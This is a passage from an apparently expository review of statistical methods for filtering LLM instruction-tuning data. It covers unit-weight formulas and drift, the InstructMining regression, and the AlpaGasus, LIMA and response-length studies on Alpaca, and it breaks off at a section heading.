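Validity can be converted into the expected quality of the examples that a filter keeps. Suppose that the score and the value of an example follow a joint normal distribution. An example whose score is one standard deviation above average then has an expected value v standard deviations above average, where v is the validity. The average advantage of the kept examples is therefore

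gain = validity × selection intensity,

where selection intensity is the average standardized score of the kept examples. For a normal distribution, it equals the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the retention rate. It is 1.755 when the filter keeps 10% of the pool and 0.80 when it keeps 50%.

With a validity of .47, the kept examples are on average 0.83 standard deviations better than the pool at 10% retention and 0.38 better at 50%. Keeping examples at random gives no improvement on average. Fitting the weights to raise the validity from .47 to .50 would add only 0.05 standard deviations at 10% retention, so the retention rate matters far more here than fitting the weights.

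This calculation ignores how examples interact in training, so it leaves out coverage, which strict filtering can reduce. At 10% retention, the scores of the kept examples have about 17% of the variance of scores in the full pool. If the score is related to topic or style, the filter narrows those too. A random sample keeps this variety on average. Filtering can therefore raise average quality by the full 0.83 and still produce a training set that is no better than a random sample.

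### When equal weights fail

In the table, the four indicators correlate .2 with one another, and their validities change from row to row. The unit-weighted formula always adds all four.

| Validities | Unit weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|
| .3, .3, .3, .3 | .47 | .47 |
| .4, .3, .3, .2 | .47 | .50 |
| .6, .1, .1, .1 | .36 | .60 |
| .3, .3, .3, −.3 | .24 | .63 |

In the last row, the developer has one sign wrong. The sum of the validities falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and the validity of the formula falls to .24, which halves the gain from filtering. Refitting would raise the formula's validity to .63, higher than before the change. The fourth indicator is now associated with worse outcomes but still correlates positively with the other three, so subtracting it, as the refitted formula does, also removes some of their irrelevant variation.

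Nearly all of this improvement comes from the sign. If the developer keeps unit weights and changes only the fourth from +1 to −1, the validity is .60. Checking a sign also takes much less data than estimating four weights precisely.

Wainer advises discarding any indicator whose direction is uncertain. Leaving out the fourth indicator gives a validity of .44 whatever its true sign, while including it gives .47 if the assumed sign is right and .24 if it is wrong. Including it therefore raises average validity only if the developer is at least 85% sure of the sign.

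The third row has one dominant indicator, which has a validity of .60 when used alone. Adding three weak indicators with equal weight lowers the validity to .36. A similar problem occurs when several indicators measure the same irrelevant property, because near-duplicates effectively count that property twice. For example, a rule might use two measures of length and two of factual accuracy, with correlations of .9 within each pair and zero between the pairs. If only accuracy matters, equal weights explain only half the variance that the best weights would. Rozeboom's average formula would give 73%, and he warned that such averages can hide much worse cases.

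Some indicators are better only up to a point. Longer responses, for example, may be better until they become padded. Let x be standardized length and suppose that a response's value is x − 0.3x², which peaks 1.67 standard deviations above the average length. Over the whole pool, length has a validity of .92. But the top 10% by length are 0.99 standard deviations better than the pool, while the top 1% are only 0.74 better, because these responses are past the peak. The gain formula predicts 1.62 and 2.45. A high correlation across the pool therefore does not guarantee that the few responses a strict filter keeps will be good. Dawes's remedy is to recode the indicator so that higher is always better, for example as closeness to an ideal length.

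The flat maximum disappears when indicators are negatively correlated. If X and Y correlate −.5, the formulas X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate only .50, and if X and Y correlate −.8, the formulas are uncorrelated. Thoroughness and brevity might be negatively correlated in this way. If so, the developer has to decide how much each should count, because knowing that both are good does little to determine their weights.

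Equal weights may still be the right choice in such a case. In *Comment*, Stine (2006) constructed four indicators, some of them negatively correlated, that each explain only 3% of the variance alone. The best formula explains 11% with two indicators, 24% with three, and 100% with all four. The four-indicator formula is a plain sum, so a developer who tested the indicators one at a time and dropped the weak ones would have discarded a perfect equal-weight predictor. Stine invented the example to show how easily artificial data can support any argument, and nothing suggests that real indicators often combine this well.

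### Drifting populations

All these calculations assume that the correlations stay the same. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), the statistician David Hand argued that they often change, and that this favors simple methods in general. He compared linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that fits a weighted sum to separate groups, with the best published result on each of ten randomly chosen datasets. It achieved between 85% and 100% of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common group. Complex methods get their additional improvement from finer details of the data, which Hand expected to change first.

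He illustrated this with 92,258 customers who took out two-year personal loans from a British bank between 1993 and 1997. He fitted a linear discriminant and a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, to every second customer among the first 5,000. He then tested both on the other customers in that group and on later ones, up to the 60,000th. The tree was better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The bank had to wait two years to learn who repaid, and by then about 40,000 customers had arrived, so the tree was losing its advantage just as the bank could have started using it.

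Friedman (2006) replied in *Comment* that the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best method on more than half of the same ten datasets. On one, its error rate was nearly six times as high, 8.3% against 1.4%. If a machine that reads zip codes makes twice as many errors, he wrote, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail. Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, accepted this for stable problems such as zip codes, but doubted that such small error rates would hold if the population changed. For a filter meant to catch dangerous examples, Friedman's ratio of error rates seems the better measure, because every example it misses ends up in the training set.

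Friedman's main objection was that complex methods do not have to fit the training data closely, because nearly all modern ones have a setting that limits the fit. An analyst who expects drift can turn up that limit. Friedman saw no reason to think that an old method would happen to limit the fit by the right amount. Hand agreed, but replied that an analyst who does not know how much drift to expect cannot choose the setting either. This reduces Hand's claim that simple methods are inherently more robust to the much narrower claim that they are a sensible default when the amount of drift is unknown.

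Ross Gayler, who built credit-scoring models, supported Hand from experience. Gayler (2006) wrote in *Comment* that the oldest data behind such a model are commonly three years old when the lender starts using it, and that the model may then run for another three. Practitioners value the flat maximum because it gives them many formulas that fit about equally well, so they can pick one that seems likely to last. As a compromise, he suggested fitting the linear formula first and then using a tree to predict only the remaining error.

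Stine wanted more real cases in which complex models had failed. His own example was a hiring model that passed its tests and then disappointed. It had taken two years to find out which employees succeeded, and by then the economy and the applicants had changed. The company had also rewritten its application form to emphasize the questions the model used. He doubted that any model, simple or complex, would have predicted well after these changes. In *Elaboration on Two Points*, Holte (2006) added that analysts can prepare for some changes. If only the cost of errors or the proportion of good and bad cases is uncertain, they can compare two classifiers across all possible values. Holte knew of no such method for changes within a group, such as a new kind of bad borrower.

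*Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) states the condition under which Hand is right. It splits the true relation into a linear part that stays the same and a nonlinear remainder that may change. Suppose a fraction *a* of the remainder carries over to the new population. A linear model ignores the remainder, so its error there is *a* times the remainder. A flexible model that learned the whole remainder in the old population has an error of 1 − *a* times the remainder. The linear model therefore has the smaller squared error whenever *a* is below one half. The proof assumes that the indicators have the same distribution in both populations. Estimation error in the flexible model would raise the threshold above one half, which favors the linear model further.

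The linear model has no such protection if the linear part changes, as Lin and colleagues stress. This happens when an indicator's sign flips between pools. A unit-weighted formula would then fail as badly as a complex one, and possibly worse, because nobody has fitted it to outcomes that might have revealed the flip.

Larger comparisons since 2006 only partly support Hand. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) trained many methods on earlier data from eight industrial datasets and tested them on later data. The methods ranked differently than they did with random splits, and XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, had a smaller lead. The more elaborate neural networks did relatively poorly, but the best methods were still fairly simple neural networks and combinations of trees, not linear formulas.

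*Beyond IID* (2026) introduced *BeyondArena*, a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes tests on later periods and on unseen groups, such as a new hospital. *TabAbax* (2026) reports Elo ratings for the 44 regression datasets. The best linear version scored 793 and a tuned neural network, RealMLP, scored 1,274, which implies that the network would win about 94% of direct comparisons. The ratings pool random splits with these harder tests, so they do not show how much of the network's lead survives a shift. They still make it hard to argue that flexible models rarely beat linear ones in practice. However, every dataset in the benchmark has at least 100 training cases and many have thousands, and a developer testing a filter will seldom have that many.

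## InstructMining: a regression formula for instruction data

Each observation used to fit a filter's weights requires a training run. In *Instruction Mining*, Cao, Kang and Sun (2023) used 129 runs to fit InstructMining, an early formula that uses indicators to choose instruction data. Their appendix lists the indicators and the result of every run, so anyone can test the formula on the original data and compare it with unit weights.

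### Nine indicators and 129 models

Cao and colleagues considered nine indicators:

| Indicator | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Input length | Length of the instruction |
| Output length | Length of the response |
| Perplexity | How improbable the response is under a language model |
| MTLD | Variety of the vocabulary |
| KNN-6 | Distance in meaning to the sixth-nearest example, a measure of diversity |
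| Reward | Score from oasst-pythia, an open reward model |
| Naturalness | Whether a person would naturally say this |
| Coherence | Whether the response follows from the conversation so far |
| Understandability | Whether the response is understandable |

UniEval, a neural network that grades dialogue, supplied the last three.

To get training sets of varying quality, they mixed several published instruction datasets in random proportions, with 1,000 examples in each mixture. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, on each of the 129 mixtures. The criterion was the trained model's loss on 80 held-out instructions. Loss is high when the model gives little probability to a good reference answer, so lower is better. They then regressed the logarithm of the loss on each mixture's average indicators, kept four indicators on the basis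 of R² and p-values, and arrived at this formula:

log(loss) = 0.0274 − 0.0078 × reward + 0.4421 × understandability − 0.3212 × naturalness − 0.1520 × coherence.

A negative weight counts in an example's favor because it lowers the predicted loss. The indicators have very different ranges, so to make the weights comparable, the last column of the next table shows each weight multiplied by its indicator's standard deviation across the mixtures.

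| Indicator | Weight | Standard error | p-value | Effect of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −0.0078 | 0.003 | .012 | −.005 |
| Understandability | +0.4421 | 0.168 | .009 | +.015 |
| Naturalness | −0.3212 | 0.107 | .003 | −.012 |
| Coherence | −0.1520 | 0.129 | .240 | −.003 |

The formula has an R² of .522, so it accounts for about half the variance in log loss. This corresponds to a validity of .72 on the mixtures Cao and colleagues used to fit it, and the validity would probably be lower on new mixtures. They had 129 runs, or about 32 for each of the formula's four indicators, which is well above Dawes's 15 to 20. But they chose those four from nine candidates using the same runs, which gives only about 14 runs per candidate.

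InstructMining also reports a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as evidence that all nine indicators are normally distributed, but the tiny p-values are evidence against a normal distribution. The mistake doesn't affect the weights, because least-squares regression doesn't require normally distributed indicators.

### Scoring three of the mixtures

The first mixture in the appendix has a reward of 1.126, an understandability of .867, a naturalness of .829 and a coherence of .961. In the order of the formula, its predicted log loss is

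0.0274 − 0.0088 + 0.3833 − 0.2663 − 0.1461 ≈ −0.010,

and e^−0.010 gives a predicted loss of .990. The model trained on this mixture had a loss of .980. The next table adds two more mixtures and scores all three with unit weights, after standardizing each indicator over the 129 published rows. For unit weights, a higher score means better data.

| Reward | Actual loss | Loss predicted by the formula | Unit weights, all positive | Unit weights, understandability negative |
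|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.929 | .960 | .966 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 1.126 | .980 | .990 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.114 | 1.048 | 1.003 | −2.6 | −3.3 |

The fitted formula ranks the three mixtures correctly, though it puts the worst one much too close to the others. A developer choosing the signs in advance would probably make all four positive, since each indicator sounds desirable, but the all-positive formula ranks the middle mixture first.

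The all-positive sum also does badly on the full set of 129 mixtures, where its validity is only .14 (counting lower loss as better). Reversing the sign of understandability raises the validity to .58, but a developer would need the training results to know that it should be reversed.

The reward score alone has a validity of .70. Adding the other three indicators, with weights fitted to the same mixtures, raises it by only .02. Unit weights fail here because one indicator dominates and another has an unexpected sign, both known weaknesses of equal weighting. But the regression's success depends little on careful weighting, since ranking the mixtures by reward alone would have worked almost as well.

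### Opposite signs for near-duplicates

Understandability and naturalness correlate .97 across the mixtures, but the formula gives them opposite signs, so their effects nearly cancel. A mixture one standard deviation above average on both has a predicted log loss only .003 higher. The two scores affect the prediction mainly through the difference between them.

A regression weight describes how the prediction changes when one indicator changes and the others stay the same. For understandability, this means comparing mixtures that are equally natural but differ in understandability. The two indicators have a correlation of .97, so naturalness accounts for 94% of the variance in understandability, and the weight is estimated from the remaining 6%.

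Cao and colleagues suggest that the odd sign comes from translation tasks, which UniEval may grade poorly and which are rare in the evaluation set. Response length is another possible explanation. In the last 13 rows of the appendix, the gap between understandability and naturalness correlates .93 with the average length of the responses. The mixture with the shortest responses, at 160 tokens, has a gap of .014, and one with 388 tokens has a gap of .062. Longer responses also went with higher loss in these experiments. The formula may therefore be penalizing long responses, even though length isn't one of its indicators. If so, it would be inaccurate for a pool in which long answers are better, as was roughly the case in the datasets of Necula and colleagues.

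An earlier version of the formula gives more reason to distrust these signs. Cao and colleagues published it in July 2023, after fitting it to 78 mixtures of 2,000 examples with the original LLaMA-7B. When they included all the indicators in that regression, naturalness and coherence counted against quality and understandability counted for it. All three signs are reversed in the later formula. Each of these weights was smaller in magnitude than its standard error, so the signs could not be determined from the data.

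The formula that they published in that first version was

log(loss) = 1.0694 − 0.1498 × reward + 0.00008 × output length − 0.9350 × KNN-6,

with an R² of .838. Only reward appears in both versions. The change of mixtures and base model was enough to replace every other indicator, including KNN-6, the only one that rewarded diversity. Coherence replaced none of them convincingly, since its p-value of .240 means that its true weight could easily be zero.

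### From mixtures to single examples

The regression uses averages over whole mixtures, but a filter must score one example at a time. This difference looks harmless for a linear formula, because the average of the examples' scores equals the score of their averages. Keeping the best-scoring examples therefore gives the set with the lowest predicted loss.

The prediction itself may be wrong, however, because of what statisticians call the ecological fallacy. Averaging over 1,000 examples shrinks the random differences between individual examples to about 3% of their original size, so the mixtures differ mainly in their proportions of each source. Suppose source A has accurate answers of about 100 words and source B has careless answers of about 300. Mixtures with more of A have shorter responses and train better models, so the regression associates length with lower quality. Within each source,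 though, longer answers might be better because they explain more. The formula would then pick the shortest answers in A, which are its worst.

Selection also applies the formula far outside the range of the mixtures used to fit it. No random mixture consists entirely of examples with exceptional scores, so the regression has no data on how a model trained on such a set would perform. Cao and colleagues tested this by applying their first version of the formula to Dolly, a dataset that was not used in the fitting and contains 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks. They trained models on four sets with different scores and on two random sets.

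| Set from Dolly | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random, first draw | 1.205 | 1.367 |
| Random, second draw | 1.193 | 1.357 |
| Selected, worst score | 1.026 | 1.371 |
| Selected, third-best score | .975 | 1.370 |
| Selected, second-best score | .850 | 1.359 |
| Selected, best score | .749 | 1.349 |

On the new pool, the formula ranked the four selected sets in the right order. But it predicted that the best set's loss would be 37% lower than the random sets' losses, and the actual difference was 1%. Two of the selected sets did worse than both random sets, although the formula had predicted much lower losses for them. The best set's loss was .008 lower than the better random set's, but this lead is too small to rely on because the two random sets differed by .010.

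The final version also makes predictions well outside its data. Cao and colleagues show a high-scoring example, with a predicted loss of .790, in which an assistant explains at some length why a product review is negative. A correct two-word answer to a science question, "Electromagnetic spectrum", has a predicted loss of .918, and a botched attempt to punctuate a sentence has 1.019. This order is sensible if the aim is to teach a conversational manner, but the predicted losses are too low, since the model trained on the 1,000 best examples had a loss of .958.

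### A formula made of learned scores

The reward score and the three UniEval grades in InstructMining's final formula all come from trained neural networks. The formula leaves out the countable properties that were tested, such as length and variety of vocabulary. It mechanically combines the networks' scores, much as the Hodgkin's regression combined features that doctors had coded.

The study can contribute only so much to a comparison of formulas with learned judges, because the formula's strongest input is a reward model and the regression does barely better than that reward model alone. The decisive experiment would be to train one model on the formula's choices and another on the reward model's. The ablation that Cao and colleagues ran for the final version comes close, but it never uses the reward score alone. They removed one indicator at a time, refitted the weights, and trained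 Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples selected from OpenOrca, a large collection of prompts with answers written by GPT models. They tested the resulting models on two sets of instructions, Self-Instruct and MT-Bench.

| Indicators in the formula | Loss on Self-Instruct | Loss on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All four | .958 | .711 |
| Without reward | .988 | .762 |
| Without understandability | .989 | .746 |
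| Without naturalness | .977 | .742 |
| Without coherence | .969 | .742 |
| None (random selection) | 1.001 | .746 |

The full formula clearly beat random selection. A loss .043 lower means the model gives each token of the reference answers about 4% more probability on average. Removing the reward score hurt performance most overall, and on MT-Bench it made the selected data worse than randomly selected data.

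The result for coherence is harder to believe. Its weight could easily be zero, yet leaving coherence out erased .031 of the .035 advantage on MT-Bench. The table gives one figure per condition, without repeated seeds, so chance may explain much of these differences. The same doubt applies to the full formula's lead on MT-Bench, which almost disappears when any of the four indicators is missing.

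### Where the advantage held and where it faded

Selection still lowered the loss when Cao and colleagues switched to other Llama models. On the older Llama-1-7B, selected data gave a loss .043 lower than random data on Self-Instruct and .046 lower on MT-Bench. On the larger Llama-2-13B, the differences were .024 and .006. With LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters, they were .0002 and .0007, which is practically zero, although Cao and colleagues count it as a success.

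Models trained on selected and random data scored nearly the same on benchmarks with known answers. The average over four tests was 58.65 with 10,000 selected examples and 58.74 with 10,000 random ones. With 40,000 examples, the averages were 59.25 for selected data and 58.95 for random data. Some individual tests showed larger differences at 10,000 examples. Selected data gave a higher score on ARC, a set of science questions (56.66 versus 54.78), and a lower score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions (48.26 versus 51.58).

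Loss and benchmark scores can disagree because they measure different things. Cao and colleagues suggest that loss reflects how well a model interacts with people, while the benchmarks test question answering. They also found that selected data's advantage over random data in loss shrank as the training sets grew, until the two loss curves crossed. A filter like this is therefore most useful for building a very small training set.

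The first version of InstructMining also used two LLM judges to compare answers from a model trained on selected data with answers from one trained on random data. GPT-3.5 preferred the selected-data model in 42.5% of cases and the random-data model in 26.8%. The abstract reports the 42.5%, but GPT-3.5 had also written the reference answers used to calculate the loss, so it was judging the results of a formula fitted to its own style. GPT-4 called 72.6% of the comparisons ties, with 18.1% wins and 9.3% losses for the selected-data model. On 332 instructions, that is about 60 wins to 31 losses. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but GPT-4 judged most of the selected-data model's answers to be no better.

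These experiments cover a new data pool, a different Llama model, and a different training method, LoRA. The advantage shrank to almost nothing with the new pool and with LoRA. Cao and colleagues did not test the formula with a base model from another family, on preference pairs, or on data meant to teach a model when to refuse. They also list multi-turn conversations as untested.

### Later formulas that combine many scores

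Later researchers mostly built new formulas instead of repeating the 129 runs. *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2024) groups InstructMining with InstructionGPT-4, which selects examples that combine text and images. InstructionGPT-4's selector uses indicators such as instruction length and how well the text matches the image, and the resulting model outperformed MiniGPT-4 on various tests with less data.

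*Meta-rater* (2025) describes a better way to fit weights, developed for pretraining text. The method draws random weights for 25 quality scores, selects data with those weights, and trains a small model on the selection. After hundreds of such runs, it uses regression to find the weights with the lowest predicted loss. Because every training set in the regression was selected by a weighted score, this avoids most of the mismatch between random mixtures and filtered data. The fitted weights led to an average benchmark score of 47.01, compared with 44.65 for a plain average of the same 25 scores. However, few developers could afford hundreds of training runs, even small ones.

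One problem with a plain average is that it counts overlapping scores more than once. *FIRE* (2025) adjusts each rating for how much it overlaps with the others and how reliable its source is. Li, Gao and colleagues, in *Selection of LLM Fine-Tuning Data Based on Orthogonal Rules*, address the overlap earlier by choosing grading rules whose scores overlap as little as possible. Either approach would have suited naturalness and understandability, which measure nearly the same thing.

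Plain sums work better when all the indicators are grades of a similar kind. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies small classifiers to the internal activity of a small language model to give each response a yes-or-no mark on five aspects, then adds up the marks. Llama-2-7B-Chat performed about as well after training on data filtered this way as on data filtered by DeepSeek-V3, a far larger judge. Both filters generally beat random selection, with some exceptions at medium sizes.

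*Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) reports a similar result for research papers instead of training data. A plain mean of 23 language-model scores agreed with expert scores for individual articles almost as well as a fitted sum did, and better than any single score. Rozeboom's formula predicts that a plain mean will nearly match a fitted sum when many indicators measure roughly the same thing. The mean needed no expert scores for fitting. The benefit of averaging was less clear when the researchers used average scores for whole departments as the standard.

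*Less is More* (2026) gives qualified support for combining scores. The researchers combined several quality metrics to choose 1,000 of 5,000 examples for summarizing scientific papers. On all four evaluation metrics, the resulting model beat one trained on 1,000 random examples. But the researchers also graded the models with metrics they had used to choose the data. When they selected data with SummaC, a metric that checks whether the source supports a summary, the resulting model had the highest SummaC score of all the fine-tuned models but still scored below the model without any fine-tuning.

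### Different weights for different models

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multi-Indicator Weights for Data Selection*, fitted weights without fine-tuning a model for each attempt. They put the top-scoring examples into the base model's prompt as demonstrations and counted how many questions it answered correctly on a small test set. An optimization program used the result to propose new weights. They repeated this cycle 200 times, which took 10 hours on two graphics processors, compared with an estimated 220 hours with fine-tuning.

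Song and colleagues fitted weights for eight scores on GSM8K, a dataset of school math problems, separately for three base models. The weights, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed sharply between models. The grade from an LLM judge received a weight of .05 for Qwen2.5, .65 for Mistral and .97 for Llama 3, while the number of reasoning steps received .68, .10 and .27. They conclude that good data for one model may not be good for another. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved when every selector kept 30% of the pool.

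| Training data | Mistral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no further training) | 38.67 | 79.08 | 72.10 |
| Full pool | 58.61 | 75.36 | 64.67 |
| Random | 50.80 | 75.28 | 61.49 |
| Best competing selector | 52.77 | 78.77 | 62.70 |
| One set of weights for all three models | 53.60 | 78.46 | 64.06 |
| Separate weights for each model | 55.42 | 79.00 | 65.96 |

Separate weights beat random selection by about four points on every model. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, however, did best without any training on this data. Both had already gone through instruction tuning, and selection mainly helped by limiting the damage from further tuning.

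The shared weights came from averaging the results of all three models during the optimization. They kept between 57% and 85% of the separate weights' advantage over random selection, even though the separate weights differ greatly between models. A flat maximum, where very different weights perform about equally well, would produce this result. If that is the cause, a weight of .05 for one model and .97 for another may be weak evidence about what works for either model.

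Perplexity is another reason for caution. It received a high weight for all three models, from .75 to .99, so the formula favored improbable text, although Cao and colleagues had found that higher perplexity went with higher loss. Song and colleagues did not allow negative weights, so their method could ignore an indicator but never count it against an example. They write that learned weights work better than uniform ones, but their main comparison doesn't include an equal-weight formula, so it is unclear how much of the four-point gain came from fitting the weights rather than from combining eight scores.

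## The Alpaca dataset: a language model's grades, human curation and response length

An indicator formula can consist of a single indicator. The developer then has no weights to fit and only has to decide whether higher values are better or worse. In 2024, researchers tried response length as the single indicator on Alpaca, an early public set of 52,000 instructions and responses. Another team had already filtered Alpaca with an LLM judge, and a third had assembled an alternative set of 1,000 examples largely by hand. The models in these experiments are now several generations old, but later studies still use the length rule as a baseline.

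### Grading every example for accuracy

Alpaca's responses came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and many were wrong or irrelevant. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, had ChatGPT grade all 52,002 examples. The prompt contained the instruction and the response and asked for a score from 0 to 5 on a single chosen quality, accuracy. ChatGPT had to give the score before explaining it, so it could not use the explanation to work out the score.

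After looking at the distribution of scores, they set the cut-off at 4.5, which left 9,229 examples, or 17.75% of the full set. They fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on these examples, using the same training settings as for the full set. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to 730 instructions from four test sets. It graded each pair in both orders, because LLM judges tend to favor one position. On all four test sets, training on the filtered data gave better results than training on the full set. It also gave better results than training on 9,000 randomly chosen examples.

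Three people compared the larger AlpaGasus and Alpaca models on 160 instructions. By majority vote, AlpaGasus won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. Chance is an unlikely explanation for that gap, but the raters never compared AlpaGasus with the random baseline. The benchmarks with known answers do include it. These are the scores for the smaller model:

| Benchmark | Random 9,000 | Filtered 9,000 | Full 52,000 |
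|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 31.89 | 33.76 | 33.01 |
| DROP (reading) | 25.88 | 26.03 | 25.87 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 |

Filtered data beat random data on every benchmark at both model sizes, but some of the differences are tiny. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and filtered data's lead over random data there amounts to one extra solved problem. On MMLU, the full set was best at both model sizes.

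The filter also removed a disproportionate share of the programming examples. It kept 85 of 718, but would have kept 127 at its average retention rate. Chen and colleagues blame this for the model's weak programming answers.

A looser cut-off of 4.0 kept 39,000 examples, and training on them beat training on the full set on only two of the four test sets. With Claude 2 as the grader, training on about 8,000 selected examples beat the full set on three. Chen and colleagues also filtered a version of Alpaca with responses rewritten by GPT-4. Training on a quarter of that data roughly matched training on all of it, probably because it had fewer bad responses to remove.

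### A thousand examples assembled by people

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, argued that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it a style of answering. If so, a small set of varied questions with good answers in a consistent style should be enough. They collected 1,000:

| Source | Examples | How Zhou and colleagues chose them |
|---|---|---|
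| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 400 | Votes and fixed rules |
| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 | Random article within a random category |
| Reddit stories | 150 | By hand, from the most upvoted |
| Natural Instructions | 50 | One random example from each of 50 chosen tasks |
| Their own prompts and answers | 200 | Written for the dataset |

People picked or wrote only 350 of the examples one by one. For Stack Exchange, Zhou and colleagues took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. They dropped answers with fewer than 1,200 or more than 4,096 characters, answers written in the first person, and answers that mentioned other answers. Site users supplied the judgments by voting, and a rule combined the votes with a few measurable properties. Research on hiring also favors having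 people make the judgments and a rule combine them.

Zhou and colleagues tested these rules by training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT graded answers from the model trained on filtered data about half a point higher for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 6. The test does not show how much of this difference came from the votes and how much from the 1,200-character minimum length.

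The main experiment in "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" compared a 65-billion-parameter model trained on the LIMA dataset with one trained on all of Alpaca. Crowd workers preferred the LIMA model's answers more often. This is evidence for small, careful datasets, but it doesn't compare two ways of selecting from the same pool, because LIMA's examples didn't come from Alpaca.

LIMA also included 13 examples of refusing or partly refusing a harmful request. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was most likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implicit. In one prompt, a user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, and the model suggested a drug.

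### Keeping the longest responses

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, noticed that LIMA's examples were much longer than Alpaca's. They selected the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses, about 2% of the dataset. For comparison, they used LIMA and the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the highest AlpaGasus grades. They trained Llama-2-7B on each set with the same settings and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers to 1,030 instructions.

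A model trained on the longest responses won 46.3% of comparisons against one trained on LIMA and lost 28.3%, with the rest tied. It also beat a model trained on the top-graded examples. Most of the longest responses had received a grade of 3.5, one point below the AlpaGasus cut-off, so selecting by length and selecting by grade gave almost entirely different examples. The long responses may have received lower grades because the grader was told to judge accuracy, and a longer response has more room for mistakes.

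Zhao and colleagues suggest that long responses are harder to memorize, which forces the model to learn a way of answering. They found that training loss fell more slowly on the longest responses than on random or short ones. This is consistent with their explanation, but slower learning alone does not show that the model learned something more useful.

The advantage of choosing the longest responses depended on the pool. With PaLM 2, a Google model, as the judge, the longest Alpaca responses beat a random 1,000 by 72.1% to 9.9%. In Evol-Instruct, a set of 70,000 examples with more complex instructions, the margin was only 39.7% to 31.2%. The advantage over top-graded examples was also smaller in Evol-Instruct. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the pool was better to begin with, so even selecting by grade produced fairly good examples.

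It also depended on the base model. The next table gives results on two benchmarks that use GPT-4 models as judges. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures the percentage of a model's answers that beat GPT-4 Turbo's, and MT-Bench grades answers from 1 to 10.

| Benchmark and base model | Full Alpaca | Top-graded 1,000 | LIMA | Longest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-2-7B | 2.74 | 2.69 | 2.74 | 3.16 |
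| AlpacaEval 2.0, Mistral-7B | 3.42 | 4.91 | 6.76 | 7.13 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-2-13B | 3.90 | 4.87 | 5.64 | 4.80 |
| MT-Bench, Llama-2-7B | 3.74 | 3.63 | 3.95 | 3.96 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | 5.35 | 6.06 | 6.18 | 5.80 |
| MT-Bench, Llama-2-13B | 5.40 | 4.70 | 5.18 | 5.32 |

The longest responses rank first in three of the six rows, once by only 0.01. LIMA also won the direct comparisons with Llama-2-13B, but not with the other two base models. The top-graded examples never rank first. Llama-2-7B scored 3.74 on MT-Bench after training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples, slightly higher than after training on the 1,000 top-graded ones.

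Rewriting the responses helped more than choosing among them. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 criticize and rewrite the 1,000 longest responses, Llama-2-7B's AlpacaEval score rose from 3.16 to 6.00, although the trained model's answers became slightly shorter.

### Whether the judges were rewarding length

LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, and a model trained on long responses tends to write long answers. The length rule might therefore have won because of the judge's bias. Zhao and colleagues give several replies to this objection and call them conclusive, but some are much stronger than others.

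PaLM 2's judgments agreed with GPT-4's on the main comparisons, which rules out a bias peculiar to GPT-4. But language models commonly rate longer responses higher, so both judges could share that bias.

A second reply is that the LIMA model's answers were about as long as those of the longest-responses model. That was roughly true on the 1,030 test instructions, but on AlpacaEval the longest-responses model's answers were a third longer. The Mistral results are better support, because the longest-responses model had the higher win rate even though its answers were 22% shorter than the LIMA model's. With Llama-2-13B, however, the two models' answers were almost equal in length and the LIMA model won.

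Zhao and colleagues also equalized answer lengths directly. They first prevented the models trained on full Alpaca and on top-graded data from ending an answer before 150 tokens. The judges still preferred the longest-responses model, but forcing a model to keep writing after it has finished probably produces padding. They then controlled length with prompts, which is a fairer test. For instance, they asked the top-graded model to write several paragraphs and the longest-responses model to use as few words as possible, and the answers averaged 143 and 158 tokens respectively. The longest-responses model won again. They did not repeat these tests against LIMA.

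Factual benchmarks avoid the problem because no judge grades the answers. Llama-2-7B averaged 53.1 across several of them before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the longest responses or on the top-graded ones added about one point, while fine-tuning on LIMA raised the average to 55.9. The length rule's advantage over the judge's grades therefore disappeared on these benchmarks.

The last reply is a human evaluation, in which the longest-responses model had a win rate of 71.0% over 425 comparisons on 100 instructions. The raters were told to ignore length, though we can't be sure they did. They compared the model only with one trained on full Alpaca, which AlpaGasus had also beaten in its human study. No human rater compared the length rule with LIMA or with an LLM judge's selection. The longest-responses model was also trained for 15 passes over its data with a limit of 2,048 tokens per example,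 while the full-Alpaca model was trained for three passes with a limit of 512.

Together, the replies make it unlikely that length bias explains the whole advantage over full Alpaca. They give much weaker support to the claim that choosing examples by length yields better data than using a judge or careful people.

### A regression that corrects the judge

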